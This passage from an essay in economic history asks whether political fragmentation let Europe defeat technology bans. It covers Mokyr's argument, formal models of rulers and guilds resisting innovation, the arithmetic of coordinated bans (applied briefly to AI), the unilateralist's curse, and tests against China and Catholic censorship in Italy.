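Mokyr's account differs from Jones's, in which rulers behaved well for fear of losing taxpayers. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr (2005) points out that Britain was one of Europe's most successful economies and one of its most heavily taxed. He adds that rulers did not consistently try to keep their most creative subjects. In his account, no ruler had to be tolerant, as long as none was strong enough to impose his orthodoxy on the whole continent.

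Mokyr traces the idea to Immanuel Kant as well as Hume. Kant argued in 1784 that a state which restricted its citizens' freedom would damage its trade and so lose power relative to other states. This is closer to the modern argument about bans than anything in Hume's essay, because Kant expected the loss of power to make rulers lift their restrictions.

Mokyr's example of successful coordination is the execution of the Czech religious reformer Jan Hus in 1415. A church council at Constance condemned Hus, and the secular authorities burned him, although the German king Sigismund had promised him safe passage. But Hus's followers in Bohemia later defeated several crusades, and his teaching survived.

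Power was also divided within states. Universities, boroughs and guilds had their own legal powers, and English local magistrates often had their own views about what to enforce. A thinker could sometimes find protection without crossing a border or breaking with the Church. After his trial, Galileo stayed with the archbishop of Siena, who admired him. These internal divisions help explain why censorship failed, so rivalry between states explains less of the failure. An empire that governed its provinces loosely might have offered some of the same protection.

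In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr put more weight on what Europeans had in common. Scholars belonged to what they called the Republic of Letters, a community that exchanged letters and books across borders and judged new work by shared standards. Most could read Latin. In a review for the Independent Institute, Koyama describes how a postal system that began in fifteenth-century Italy had linked all of Europe by the seventeenth century. An author censored in one country could therefore still find readers in others.

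The Republic of Letters dealt mainly with scholarship, but by the eighteenth century it also covered mechanical and technical knowledge. This makes Mokyr's argument more relevant to machines, although a printed description of a loom has limited use without someone who knows how to build one.

### How much scholars moved

In the 2005 paper, a preliminary version, Mokyr tested the argument on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. He took their biographies from the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and the Galileo Project, an online database. For each person, he counted lifetime moves, recorded whether the person died abroad and measured the distance between the places of birth and death.

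He counted deaths abroad in two ways. The broad count includes a Saxon who died in Berlin or a Scot who died in London. The narrow count excludes them because it treats Germany, Italy and Britain as single countries.

| Born | People | Average moves | Died abroad (broad) | Died abroad (narrow) | Average distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | 79 | 4.23 | 45% | 21% | 341 |
| 1500–1550 | 127 | 4.82 | 50% | 26% | 265 |
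| 1550–1600 | 163 | 3.87 | 46% | 22% | 284 |
| 1600–1650 | 219 | 3.37 | 24% | 14% | 257 |
| 1650–1700 | 215 | 3.31 | 32% | 12% | 305 |
| 1700–1750 | 382 | 3.62 | 34% | 16% | 384 |
| All | 1,185 | 3.72 | 36% | 17% | 317 |

Mokyr reasoned that better transport should have made people move more over time. If they moved less, one explanation would be that rulers had become more tolerant and fewer scholars had to flee. People born after 1600 did move less often than those born in the sixteenth century, and fewer of them died abroad. Mokyr says all three measures declined, but the third, average distance, was greatest for the last group.

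It is hard to see what result about how often scholars moved would have counted against Mokyr's theory. Frequent moves would show that scholars could escape, while infrequent moves could mean that rulers had stopped persecuting people who could leave. Mokyr acknowledges a version of this problem, and he also says that nobody could separate flight from moves for work or study without examining each life in detail.

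Another drawback of the broad count is that a region with more borders will have more deaths abroad even if its people move no more than others. Italians often died outside the state of their birth, but they moved 3.33 times on average, slightly less than people from the British Isles.

Mokyr also describes ten "successful rebels" who took advantage of Europe's divisions, which could be dangerous. Tommaso Campanella spent twenty-seven years in a Naples prison before he reached France. Petrus Ramus fled Paris repeatedly, but he was there in 1572 when Catholics massacred Protestants, and they murdered him despite the king's promise of protection. Pierre Bayle lived in relative safety in Rotterdam, but his brother died in a French jail, reputedly because the authorities could not reach Bayle himself.

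The sample cannot show that scholars in empires were worse off, since only 24 of its members were born in the Middle East or Asia. Mokyr writes that, as far as the evidence shows, Chinese and Islamic thinkers could not go elsewhere, but he gives a counterexample. The Chinese scholar Chu Shun-shui, who stayed loyal to the Ming after their fall in 1644, fled to Vietnam, where he was imprisoned, and to Japan, which twice refused to let him stay before accepting him. He became adviser to a powerful lord. But he had no equivalent of the Republic of Letters to carry his ideas back to China, where his work remained unknown until Chinese refugees came across it in Japan after 1898.

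### The objection from India, the Middle East and Africa

Mokyr accepts that fragmentation alone did not make Europe inventive. India, the Middle East and Africa were also fragmented, but they were not as inventive.

Mokyr argues that an innovator also needs a large market. It takes as much work to write a book on astronomy for one small state as for a whole continent, so authors in small, isolated states have less reason to write one. In his view, Europe stood out because it combined many governments with a single community of readers.

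The medieval Middle East is a problem for this theory because it was also politically divided and had a shared scholarly culture. Scholars there wrote to one another in Arabic and travelled between rival courts. In a 2005 paper, Mokyr suggests an answer from the historian Bernard Lewis, who argued that Muslims came to believe they already possessed all useful knowledge, and that their word for innovation came to suggest heresy. But this answer adds another condition to the theory, a willingness to challenge authority, and moves Mokyr closer to Landes's emphasis on culture.

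Some of his evidence for the contrast is also doubtful, since the 2007 paper repeats the poorly supported claim that the Islamic world prohibited printing until the eighteenth century.

Each new condition makes the theory fit Europe better and leaves less for fragmentation to explain. Among the regions Mokyr compares, only Europe meets all the conditions, so he can't test them together on a second case.

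The objection does less damage to the claim about bans, because a smuggler like Hoffmann could defeat one without a continent-wide community of scholars.

### What Mokyr says now

Mokyr gave his Nobel lecture in Stockholm on 8 December 2025. In the slides, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2025), he still credits competition between nations with helping science and technology, but he calls fragmentation a "knife-edge problem" because it can lead to disasters such as the outbreak of war in August 1914. He lists freedom of movement among the four things that matter most for producing new knowledge, and warns that scientists and engineers will go elsewhere if immigration policy makes a country less welcoming.

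Mokyr has become harsher about people who oppose technology on principle. In 1992 he treated their fear of risk as a legitimate preference, even if he did not share it. In the 2025 slides, he lists "technophobic hysteria peddlers" alongside anti-vaccine movements as examples of failure in the market for ideas. He does not mention critics of AI in the slides, and he presents AI as a research assistant that could speed up work in medicine, materials science and energy.

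In an interview two days before the lecture (Nobel Prize, *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr*, 2025), Mokyr said that the effects of AI will depend largely on the people who use it. He found this worrying, and asked who would control AI and who would regulate it. He evidently regards regulation as an open question, and did not say that rivalry between states would make it futile.

In the same interview, he saw two ways of coping with climate change, a global political agreement to phase out fossil fuels or new technology, and said that the political solution was not on the horizon. He hoped AI would help with the technology. In the published version of the lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026), he similarly says that public and private institutions may not recognise the coming dangers in time. His pessimism about fossil fuels may not apply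 to AI, since giving up a fuel that every economy already burns is a different task from agreeing not to build something.

Mokyr has also questioned how far history can guide such decisions. The day before the lecture, he told an audience at Sweden's engineering academy (IVA) that life has changed too much for the past to teach us much, and IVA's *Lessons of history are almost completely useless!* (2025) takes its title from that remark. He was probably exaggerating for effect, since his optimism in the lecture rested on conditions he had found in early modern Europe, although he added that it depended on whether "the patterns of the past hold up".

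## Formal models of when rulers block a technology

In Mokyr's simulation, a group of countries stays inventive only if competition changes what happens inside each country. The simulation leaves out the rulers and guilds who would have to make that change. Other economists have modelled them, and their models show what a neighbour's success has to threaten before rulers and guilds stop resisting a new technology.

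### Rulers who fear losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain why some rulers block techniques that would increase output, even though they could tax the gains. New techniques upset the existing order, and a ruler may accept a poorer country in exchange for a more secure hold on power.

Their model has one ruler, the citizens he taxes and a supply of people who could replace him. Each period goes like this:

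1. The ruler allows or blocks a new technique. It costs nothing to adopt and would multiply output by α, a number greater than 1.
2. Everyone learns what share of output the country would lose by replacing him. This cost varies by chance, and it is negative when the country would be better off without him.
3. The citizens keep him or replace him. A newcomer decides about the technique afresh, and he always allows it.
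4. Whoever now rules collects taxes. A ruler who has lost power gets nothing from then on.

The ruler's advantage over challengers, μ, is low when political competition is fierce. At μ = 0, replacing him is as likely to help the country as to harm it. Blocking the technique multiplies his advantage by γ, because a new industry could enrich his opponents. The industry could also make revolts harder to predict, so he would no longer know where to station his troops.

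If he allows the technique, the citizens will have it whoever rules, so they remove him only when the cost of doing so is negative. The cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of μ, which gives him a ½ + μ chance of keeping power. If he blocks the technique, the citizens can gain α − 1 by removing him, and his chance becomes ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Neither chance can go above 1 or below 0. Since power is worth α times as much with the technique as without it, he allows it when

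α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

The numbers in the following table are invented. The technique raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1), and blocking it doubles the ruler's advantage (γ = 2). A payoff of 1 means keeping power for certain at the old level of output.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of keeping power if he allows it | Payoff from allowing | Payoff from blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
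| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Allows |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.66 | 0.60 | Allows |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.77 | 0.80 | Blocks |
| 0.3 | 80% | 0.88 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Allows |

A ruler with no advantage over his rivals has to allow a new technology, because the citizens would probably replace him with someone who would allow it. A ruler whom nobody can remove also allows it, since it raises his tax revenue without threatening his power. The rulers in between have a reason to block it, because they have a good chance of keeping power but could lose it if the technology changed the country.

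Rulers in the model also block small improvements more readily than large ones. At μ = 0.2, a ruler blocks a 10 per cent gain if doing so multiplies his advantage by more than 1.85. He would never block a technique that doubled output, however much blocking strengthened him, because allowing it would be worth 1.4 to him and blocking it at most 1. In practice, such a large improvement would probably upset the political order much more than a small one would. His chance of keeping power if he allowed it could be well below the 70 per cent assumed here, so he might block it.

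Acemoglu and Robinson then add a foreign state that might invade and remove the ruler. A richer country is harder to conquer. Suppose the ruler at μ = 0.2 has an 80 per cent chance of escaping conquest if he blocks the technique and an 88 per cent chance if he allows it. Blocking is now worth 0.64 to him and allowing it 0.68, so he allows it. At μ = 0.3, blocking is worth 0.80 and allowing it 0.77, so he still blocks it.

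The threat doesn't change the more secure ruler's decision because the technique does too little to protect him. In the model, a technique that raises output by 10 per cent can raise his chance of escaping conquest by at most a tenth. This may help explain why Japan's warring lords adopted guns much faster than Prussia allowed the ribbon loom.

A ban can also end without any foreign threat. In a further version of the model, rulers draw income from a source the technique does not improve, such as estates worked by serfs. The larger this income, the more likely they are to block the technique. But each time a ruler falls, his successor lets in a new technique and output rises. Taxes on that output can eventually matter so much more than income from the estates that even established rulers stop blocking.

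### Railways in Austria and Russia

The best historical cases for the model are monarchs who held back railways. Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and his empire got its first one only after he died in 1835. Builders needed his consent, so he could block railways without a general ban. In Russia, the government of Nicholas I (1825–55) feared that industry would concentrate discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them move about.

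Russia and Austria-Hungary both had powerful rivals in the European state system, yet their rulers resisted new technology for decades. On the economic historian Paul Bairoch's index of industrial output per head, Britain rose from 16 in 1800 to 64 in 1860, while Russia rose only from 6 to 8 and Austria-Hungary from 7 to 11.

Russia changed course after it lost the Crimean War of 1853–56. Alexander II probably concluded that backward technology had left the country exposed, and he began a large programme of railway building and freed the serfs. This supports the claim that rivalry defeats local restrictions, although in Russia that happened only after a lost war. In Austria, the change followed a domestic threat, the revolution of 1848.

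It is harder to say whether the model explains why these rulers resisted and others did not. Acemoglu and Robinson put the British and later the German aristocracy among the secure elites, and the Russian and Austrian monarchies in the middle. But Nicholas appointed every minister and could veto any policy, so he seems very secure. The main reason to put him in the middle is that he feared for his position, and the model was supposed to explain that fear. Acemoglu and Robinson call their readings of history speculative and say that researchers need a way to measure political competition. Until researchers have one, rulers are placed in the middle partly because they blocked a technology.

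The model also fits monarchs better than guilds. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a group strong enough to block a technique could instead allow it and take a share of the gains, so the group will fear losing power more than losing income. British landowners, who controlled Parliament, did not stop industrialisation even though it hurt land values. A weavers' guild could ask the council for a ban but usually could not tax merchants' profits, so it had good reason to fight over income alone, as Mokyr supposed.

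### Rulers who compete for taxpayers

Karayalcin built a model of Jones's argument about taxpayers slipping over the border. In the model, households produce, save and pay tax. The ruler sets the tax rate and divides the revenue between his own consumption and public services such as roads, courts and irrigation, which make everyone more productive.

In an empire, households cannot leave. The emperor still has a reason to hold taxes down, because heavy taxes discourage saving and leave him less to tax later. But he taxes more than his subjects would like and keeps some of the money.

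In the model of a state system, households can move at no cost and take their capital with them, so they choose the ruler who offers them the best life. If one ruler keeps part of the tax revenue for himself, a rival can offer a better deal and attract all of that ruler's subjects. Every ruler therefore sets the tax rate that makes the economy grow fastest and spends all the revenue on services.

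In Karayalcin's main numerical example, the emperor takes 38 per cent of output in tax and keeps 12 per cent of that revenue for himself. Under the same assumptions, competing rulers take one-third of output in tax. Spending on services is about a third of output in both cases, so competition removes only the emperor's private share, a little under 5 per cent of output. An emperor who cared less about the future, perhaps because he expected a rival to overthrow him, would keep more. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real empire.

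Two competing states are enough to produce this result. If moving cost nothing, adding more states would make no difference. When moving is expensive, a ruler can presumably keep roughly what it would cost his subjects to leave. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that Europe benefited from having very many polities, since how easily people could move between them mattered more.

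Karayalcin's historical evidence suggests that landowners' ability to act together depended partly on politics. Landowners in late medieval England and early modern eastern Europe both had an interest in keeping labour in place, but only the eastern nobles managed to act together. English lords took in one another's runaway tenants and broke the laws that limited wages, and the courts rarely punished them. In eastern Europe, nobles with close links to the monarchy got cities barred from sheltering runaway serfs.

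The model does not include technology bans. It implies that a ruler could not profit from a ban that made every household poorer, because everyone would leave. But the households in the model are all alike, whereas a real ban pleases some taxpayers and harms others. An earlier model by Garner and Chaudhry, which Karayalcin cites, is more relevant to bans. In it, rulers who block new technology risk losing territory and revenue to neighbours who allow it, and an emperor without strong neighbours faces less risk.

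### Guilds that compete for customers

The third model concerns the people who asked for bans. In *Spatial competition, innovation and institutions*, Desmet, Greif and Parente (2020) consider producers who could adopt labour-saving techniques and guilds that could resist them. Desmet and colleagues argue that when guilds can resist, industrialisation depends on how strongly the guilds' territories compete with one another, rather than on market size as such. Economists often assume instead that producers adopt such techniques once the market is large enough to repay the expense.

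Suppose a town has 100 ribbon weavers, and a new loom halves the labour that each ribbon takes. The weavers all keep their work only if sales at least double. If the town sells only to its own residents, and cheaper ribbon raises sales by half, it needs only 75 weavers, so the weavers' guild resists. A town ten times larger would have 1,000 weavers and work for 750, and its guild would have just as much reason to resist.

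Now suppose that people in the next town can easily buy the ribbon too. The lower price attracts them, sales triple, and the first town needs 150 weavers, so its guild gains from the loom. The next town's guild loses customers whether or not it bans the loom, so a ban no longer protects its members.

This logic may help answer Desmet and Parente's question about why guild resistance collapsed when it did. Towns could not compete closely until goods moved cheaply between them. Better transport could have weakened the guilds without a change in the number of states.

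The model also makes national borders less important. Two towns in one kingdom can compete for the same customers, as English cloth districts did when the West of England lost ground to regions where workers resisted machines less. Towns in an empire could compete in the same way, as long as each guild's authority ended at the edge of its own town. The model therefore supports a claim about divided guild powers, which is weaker than the claim that Europe needed rival states.

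The model also makes it puzzling that Mokyr's master printers resisted a better press, since each town's guild could have gained by being the first to accept it. Perhaps the press would not have brought a town enough new business to replace the work it eliminated.

### The chance that every state bans

None of these models gives the probability that every government bans the same technique. If n capable states each independently ban it with probability p, as in the earlier example of European rulers, the chance that they all ban it is pⁿ.

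States may also share reasons for their decisions. They might read the same research or react to the same accident. Suppose that with probability c they all decide alike, and otherwise they decide independently. The chance that they all ban becomes

c × p + (1 − c) × pⁿ

The table shows both cases for p = 0.95, with c = 0.5 in the right-hand column. The values are illustrative, since nobody knows the probabilities for any real technology.

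| Capable states | Always independent | Alike half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 93% |
| 5 | 77% | 86% |
| 10 | 60% | 77% |
| 50 | 8% | 51% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 48% |

If fifty states decide independently, at least one will almost certainly allow the technique, even though each is very likely to ban it. Each state would need about a 98.6 per cent chance of banning it for there to be an even chance that all fifty do.

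Shared reasons change the result most when there are many states. If states decide alike half the time, the chance that all of them block the technology is 51 per cent with fifty states and 48 per cent with 200. Having the fifty decide alike nine times in ten has a much larger effect, raising the chance to 86 per cent, the same as for five states that decide alike half the time.

The count should include only states that could develop the technology. A state that could not develop it is certain not to, so its p is 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The world has nearly two hundred states, but if only five could develop AI, the calculation has five terms.

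The least willing state also matters more than the average. If four states each have a 99 per cent chance of banning and the fifth has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all five ban is 48 per cent. Even if the first four were certain to ban, that chance would rise only to 50 per cent.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits into Australia and released them. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who thought it was a good idea. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

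Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. Several people who all want the common good can each take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The person with the highest estimate therefore decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the further that estimate is likely to be above the true value.

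The problem resembles one that economists know from auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) notes that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

In Bostrom and colleagues' main numerical example, the action's harm equals the typical size of the errors (one standard deviation). Each person then has about an 84 per cent chance of correctly holding back. This is p in the earlier formula, so the chance that at least one of n people acts is 1 − pⁿ, which is about 50 per cent for four people. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. If each country also had an 84 per cent chance of correctly holding back, the chance that at least one would go ahead by mistake would be 97 per cent.

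The same arithmetic favours having many rulers when a technique is beneficial. Suppose a technique is as good as the earlier action was bad. A single emperor has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly refusing it, but the chance that five independent rulers all refuse it is about 1 in 10,000. The five rulers are more likely to let in the harmful action, which at least one of them takes by mistake 58 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the emperor.

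Jones and Diamond saw the large number of European rulers as insurance because they were thinking of useful techniques, while Bostrom and colleagues were thinking of harmful ones. They could all agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether fragmentation is good, because that depends on whether the techniques governments want to ban are mostly useful or mostly dangerous.

An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes a more favourable view, noting that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. That is a fair point about ordinary inventions, and the records of Europe's guilds contain many bans that now look foolish. But history is a poor guide to the worst cases, because if a single decision had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

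Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts, although sharing it may be dangerous. They can also allow for the likelihood that whoever wants to act alone is too optimistic. In one version of the model, with errors of typical size 1, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four.

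Voting would help even more. If five countries each have an 84 per cent chance of recognising that an action is harmful, a majority will approve it only about 3 per cent of the time, whereas if each decides alone, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. As more countries are added, the majority becomes less likely to make this mistake, but at least one country acting alone becomes more likely to. But a vote works only if the countries that lose it obey, and no government in a state system has the authority to make the others do so.

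A joint ban has a further weakness if it needs every country's consent, because any one of them can block it. A ban worth having could fail because one government underestimated its value. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, with the most pessimistic member deciding for everyone, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

### When one state's decision changes the others'

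The curse arises among people who make honest mistakes about the common good. Rival states also stand to gain by using a technology that others have banned, so p is probably lower for a profitable or militarily useful technology than honest error alone would suggest.

Rulers' decisions also affect one another, as when Frederick II of Prussia allowed the ribbon loom because Swiss and Dutch weavers were already using it. A state's willingness to keep a ban should therefore fall after another state has dropped its own.

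Suppose that each of five states has a 95 per cent chance of banning a technique as long as none of the others has allowed it. The chance that all five ban it is 77 per cent. Suppose also that once one state allows the technique, each of the other four has only a 50 per cent chance of keeping its ban. The chance that all four keep their bans is then about 6 per cent. While every capable state bans the technique, none faces pressure from rivals to allow it, but once one state drops its ban, the others can quickly follow.

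Sometimes a state or a person abandons restraint only because they believe a rival has gone ahead. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

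Shared reasons can therefore work against a ban as well as for it. If governments all see the same danger in a technology, they are likely to refrain from developing it together, but if they all suspect a rival of developing it secretly, they are likely to abandon the ban together.

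## Tests of the explanation against Europe, China and modern states

Researchers cannot rerun European history under a single emperor to test whether rivalry between states made the difference. Instead, they have worked through alternative histories, compared periods within one country, or measured how quickly modern states adopt new technology. Most of them were studying economic growth or the spread of knowledge, not technology bans.

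### Scheidel's alternative histories

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel asks how easily Europe could have ended up as one empire. He uses counterfactuals that follow two rules, which Koyama describes in his review. Each counterfactual must change real history as little as possible, and the argument must not depend on later events that the change might have set off. If it takes large changes to history to produce an empire, that empire was unlikely.

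Scheidel finds few small changes to history that could have stopped Rome. Alexander the Great might have done so by turning west in the fourth century BCE, but Hannibal's chances a century later were poor. Rome could call up far more men than its enemies. Koyama estimates that in 225 BCE it had 160,000 soldiers out of about three million people, or 5.3 per cent, when most farming societies kept less than 1 per cent under arms.

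Rome's rise had been hard to prevent, and after the empire fell in the west, creating a second one was about as hard. Justinian, who ruled from Constantinople, had the best chance. He reconquered Italy and North Africa in the sixth century, but invasions and plague soon undid his work. Later conquerors had even less chance because the Roman tax system had disappeared from western Europe. They would have had to build a new one while also subduing nobles, cities and the Church, whereas each new dynasty in China could revive the land tax.

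Some critics think Scheidel's second rule is too strict, since small events can have large consequences. Koyama replies that Scheidel only needs to show that a lasting empire was unlikely. Koyama also warns that counterfactuals depend on assumptions about how an economy works. For example, Robert Fogel calculated in 1964 that railways had added little to American growth, but he assumed that markets were fully competitive. Two later economists dropped that assumption and found that railways had mattered much more.

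Scheidel thinks a surviving Roman empire would have resembled the Byzantine one, which regulated its economy, managed its church and never developed western Europe's communes, guilds, public debt or parliaments. His argument is about growth, but it complicates the claim that political division made bans fail, because guilds asked for many of Europe's bans. If Scheidel is right, political division helped produce both the guilds and the rivals who undermined them, and a united Europe might have had fewer bans.

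A historian could apply Scheidel's method to a single ban, the Holy Roman emperor's order of 1685 against machine-made ribbon. If the Swiss had never left the Empire's jurisdiction, the emperor could have outlawed Basel's looms as well as their ribbon, but he would have needed a bureaucracy like China's to stop the weaving. Adding that bureaucracy to the counterfactual would break the method's first rule. Basel's formal independence therefore probably mattered less in this case than the emperor's weakness.

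### A simulated map of Eurasia

*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) simulates alternative histories on a computer. It divides the world's land into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Each hexagon starts in 1000 BCE as an independent state. In every five-year step up to 1500 CE, neighbouring states may fight, and the winner takes one hexagon from the loser. Hexagons on a state's border may also break away.

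Fertile hexagons see more fighting because they are worth more to a conqueror. When states A and B fight, A's chance of winning is

A's resources ÷ (A's resources + B's resources) × 1 ÷ (1 + g)

The parameter g measures how much mountains, heat or cold hinder an army. On easy ground g is 0, and a state with three times its enemy's resources wins 75 per cent of the time. In very rugged terrain, where g is 2, the stronger state wins 25 per cent of the time and the weaker one 8 per cent, and no land changes hands in the remaining two-thirds of cases.

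Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's land and adding up the squares. A region under one state scores 1, and a region split among five equal states scores 0.2. They ran each version of the simulation 30 times.

| What the simulation includes | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles and differences in fertility | Passes 0.5 after about 1,500 years, then approaches 1 | Still about 0.2 in 1500 |
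| Differences in fertility only | Unites first | Unites a few centuries later |
| Obstacles only | Almost the same as with both | Almost the same as with both |
| Neither | Unites at about Europe's pace | Unites at about China's pace |

These results counter an objection from the economic historian Philip Hoffman, who pointed out that China is more mountainous than Europe. About 33 per cent of China's traditional farming lands lie above 1,000 metres, compared with 6 per cent of Europe. But China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, away from the large northern plain where most of the states that unified the country began. Europe's mountains separate Italy and Spain from France, and its best farmland is scattered, as Jones had argued.

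Small states such as Venice and the Dutch Republic survived partly because they were rich enough to defend themselves. If wealth kept Europe divided, the link between division and wealth would be poor evidence that division made Europe rich. The simulation also helps with this problem, because Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues left any effect of division on economic growth out of their model, and Europe still stayed divided in it.

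However, the simulated states do not invent or ban anything, so the study explains why Europe had rival states without testing how those states affected technology. It also stops in 1500, before the gig mill, the ribbon loom and most of the mergers among Europe's states.

### Chinese inventions in united and divided periods

China was united for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BCE to 1911, by a count that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite. Researchers can therefore compare long periods of unity and division in the same country.

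Yasheng Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the Chinese Historical Invention Dataset to trace Chinese inventiveness over time. *Lessons of History*, published by Stanford's centre on China's economy (SCCEI), summarises his 2023 lecture at the university on the results. He found that inventiveness peaked between the fourth century BCE and the sixth century CE, declined until the thirteenth century and declined again until the twentieth. He argues that China invented more when there was more political and ideological competition. He links the decline to the rise of empires and ideological conformity, but says only that the link is potentially causal.

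The dates roughly support Huang, since division and inventiveness both declined across his eras. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues list four long periods of division: 475–221 BCE, 220–589, 907–960 and 1127–1279. If each of Huang's eras ends with the last year of a century, these periods take up about 55 per cent of the first era, 29 per cent of the second and none of the third.

But three eras are only three observations, and much else changed in China over 2,300 years. The first era also includes about four centuries of united rule under the Qin and Han dynasties, and papermaking dates from the Han. A count by century would show whether China produced more inventions before and after the Han than during it. Early periods may have an advantage in such a count, because people can invent something as basic as paper only once.

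Huang's correlation also does not show that emperors suppressed inventions. The civil service examinations tested candidates on the Confucian classics, which gave ambitious men a reason to study those rather than machines. Qing rulers also persecuted writers in what historians call literary inquisitions, which were closer to a ban but targeted dissent. Huang sees some advantages in unity, and he thinks China has done best when it combined large-scale government support with competition and freedom of thought.

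### Song China

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the usual counterexample to the idea that large states hold back invention. Its subjects developed movable type, gunpowder weapons and elaborate water-driven clocks while Europe's small states had nothing comparable.

The most common reply is that the Song had rivals to the north: the Khitan, the Tanguts and finally the Jurchen, who took northern China in 1127. The historian Tonio Andrade, whose work Koyama discusses, argues that China was often divided and often at war until the Qing imposed peace after 1683. Andrade also accepts that competition between states drives military innovation, which would explain the gunpowder weapons. Such competition explains movable type less well, since it was not a military technology.

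Whether the Song count as united also depends on the definition. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues treat China as divided only after 1127, which places movable type and the most famous of the clocks, both from the eleventh century, in a united period. By Andrade's classification, the Song made these inventions under pressure from rivals. The Song cannot count against the theory if its supporters can choose the classification after seeing the evidence.

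The most famous clock did not last long. Armies of the rival Jurchen state carried it off when they captured the Song capital in 1127. This loss does not fit Diamond's claim that China lost its clocks because of an emperor's order.

Another reply is that the Song economy flourished but did not begin modern growth. The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such episodes "efflorescences", bursts of prosperity based on trade and growing cities that did not lead to continuous innovation. Huang goes further and puts the Song in his first period of decline. If he is right, the dynasty was less inventive than its reputation suggests.

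Song China is a bigger problem for the claim about growth than for the claim about bans. An emperor with the power to suppress any technique might still have allowed most of them, so the Song record could count against the claim about bans only if the court had tried to suppress a technique and failed.

### Catholic censorship in Italy

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, studied an actual prohibition, the Catholic Church's ban on certain books. The University of Paris issued an index of forbidden books in 1544, and Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman one in 1559. They listed scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted the editions of their works in modern library catalogues, and checked whether the Church had banned any of them.

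The following table gives the median number of publications per published scholar.

| Region | 1400–69 | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 72 | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Britain and Ireland | 15 | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| Germany and Austria | 8 | 47 | 59 | 120 | 97 |
| France | 20 | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Spain and Portugal | 32 | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| All Europe | 27 | 53 | 61 | 59 | 51 |

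Italy led until about 1540 and then fell behind, around the time the Church began to publish its lists of banned books. But historians have also blamed the decline on powerful guilds, plague, war and the shift of trade to the Atlantic.

To isolate the effect of censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation of authors draws on the books left by the previous one. Printers choose between books that conform to Church teaching and books that do not. When the Church removes some of the nonconforming books, the next generation has fewer unorthodox ideas to build on and puts more of its talent into safe subjects, so the loss grows over time.

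The Church censored an estimated 18 per cent of non-conformist books, enough to reduce the share of non-conformist authors from 52 per cent in 1470–1550 to 29 per cent in 1680–1750. Without censorship, average output per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher. Output is measured on a logarithmic scale, so this does not mean 43 per cent more books. Italian incomes fell by about 20 per cent over the same period, and if they had stayed level, output would have been only 12 per cent higher.

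The exact figures depend on the model because they come from simulating an Italy without the Index. But two other groups of economists, one studying printed books and the other Venetian publishers, also found that censorship reduced publishing.

These results support one part of the argument about bans and weaken another. The Church also banned books by foreigners but struggled to enforce its bans outside Italy, and scholars in Britain and Germany overtook the Italians. The bans worked in Italy but failed to hold back the rest of Europe.

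The prohibition did great damage in Italy, even though the Church caught fewer than one in five of the books it targeted. Italy was itself divided among several states, including Venice, Tuscany and the kingdom of Naples. Some of them resisted the Roman censors, but recent estimates suggest that enforcement reached further beyond the Pope's own lands than historians used to think. Hume's remark that the Church was like one large state seems to fit Italy better than Europe as a whole.

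Foreign success did not make the Church give up its Index either, and the Church kept it until 1966. The share of authors it censored fell over time, but Blasutto and de la Croix point out that the best authors may have moved to permitted subjects. Most of the listed books had little to do with machines, and losing astronomers would have hurt a state less quickly than losing weavers.

### Modern states and the balance of power

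The third step of the argument, that rivals gain from a technique and put pressure on those who refuse it, should also apply to modern states. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a similar claim with two hundred years of data on when countries adopted new technologies. Most countries use technology invented elsewhere, so how quickly they adopt it strongly affects how rich they become.

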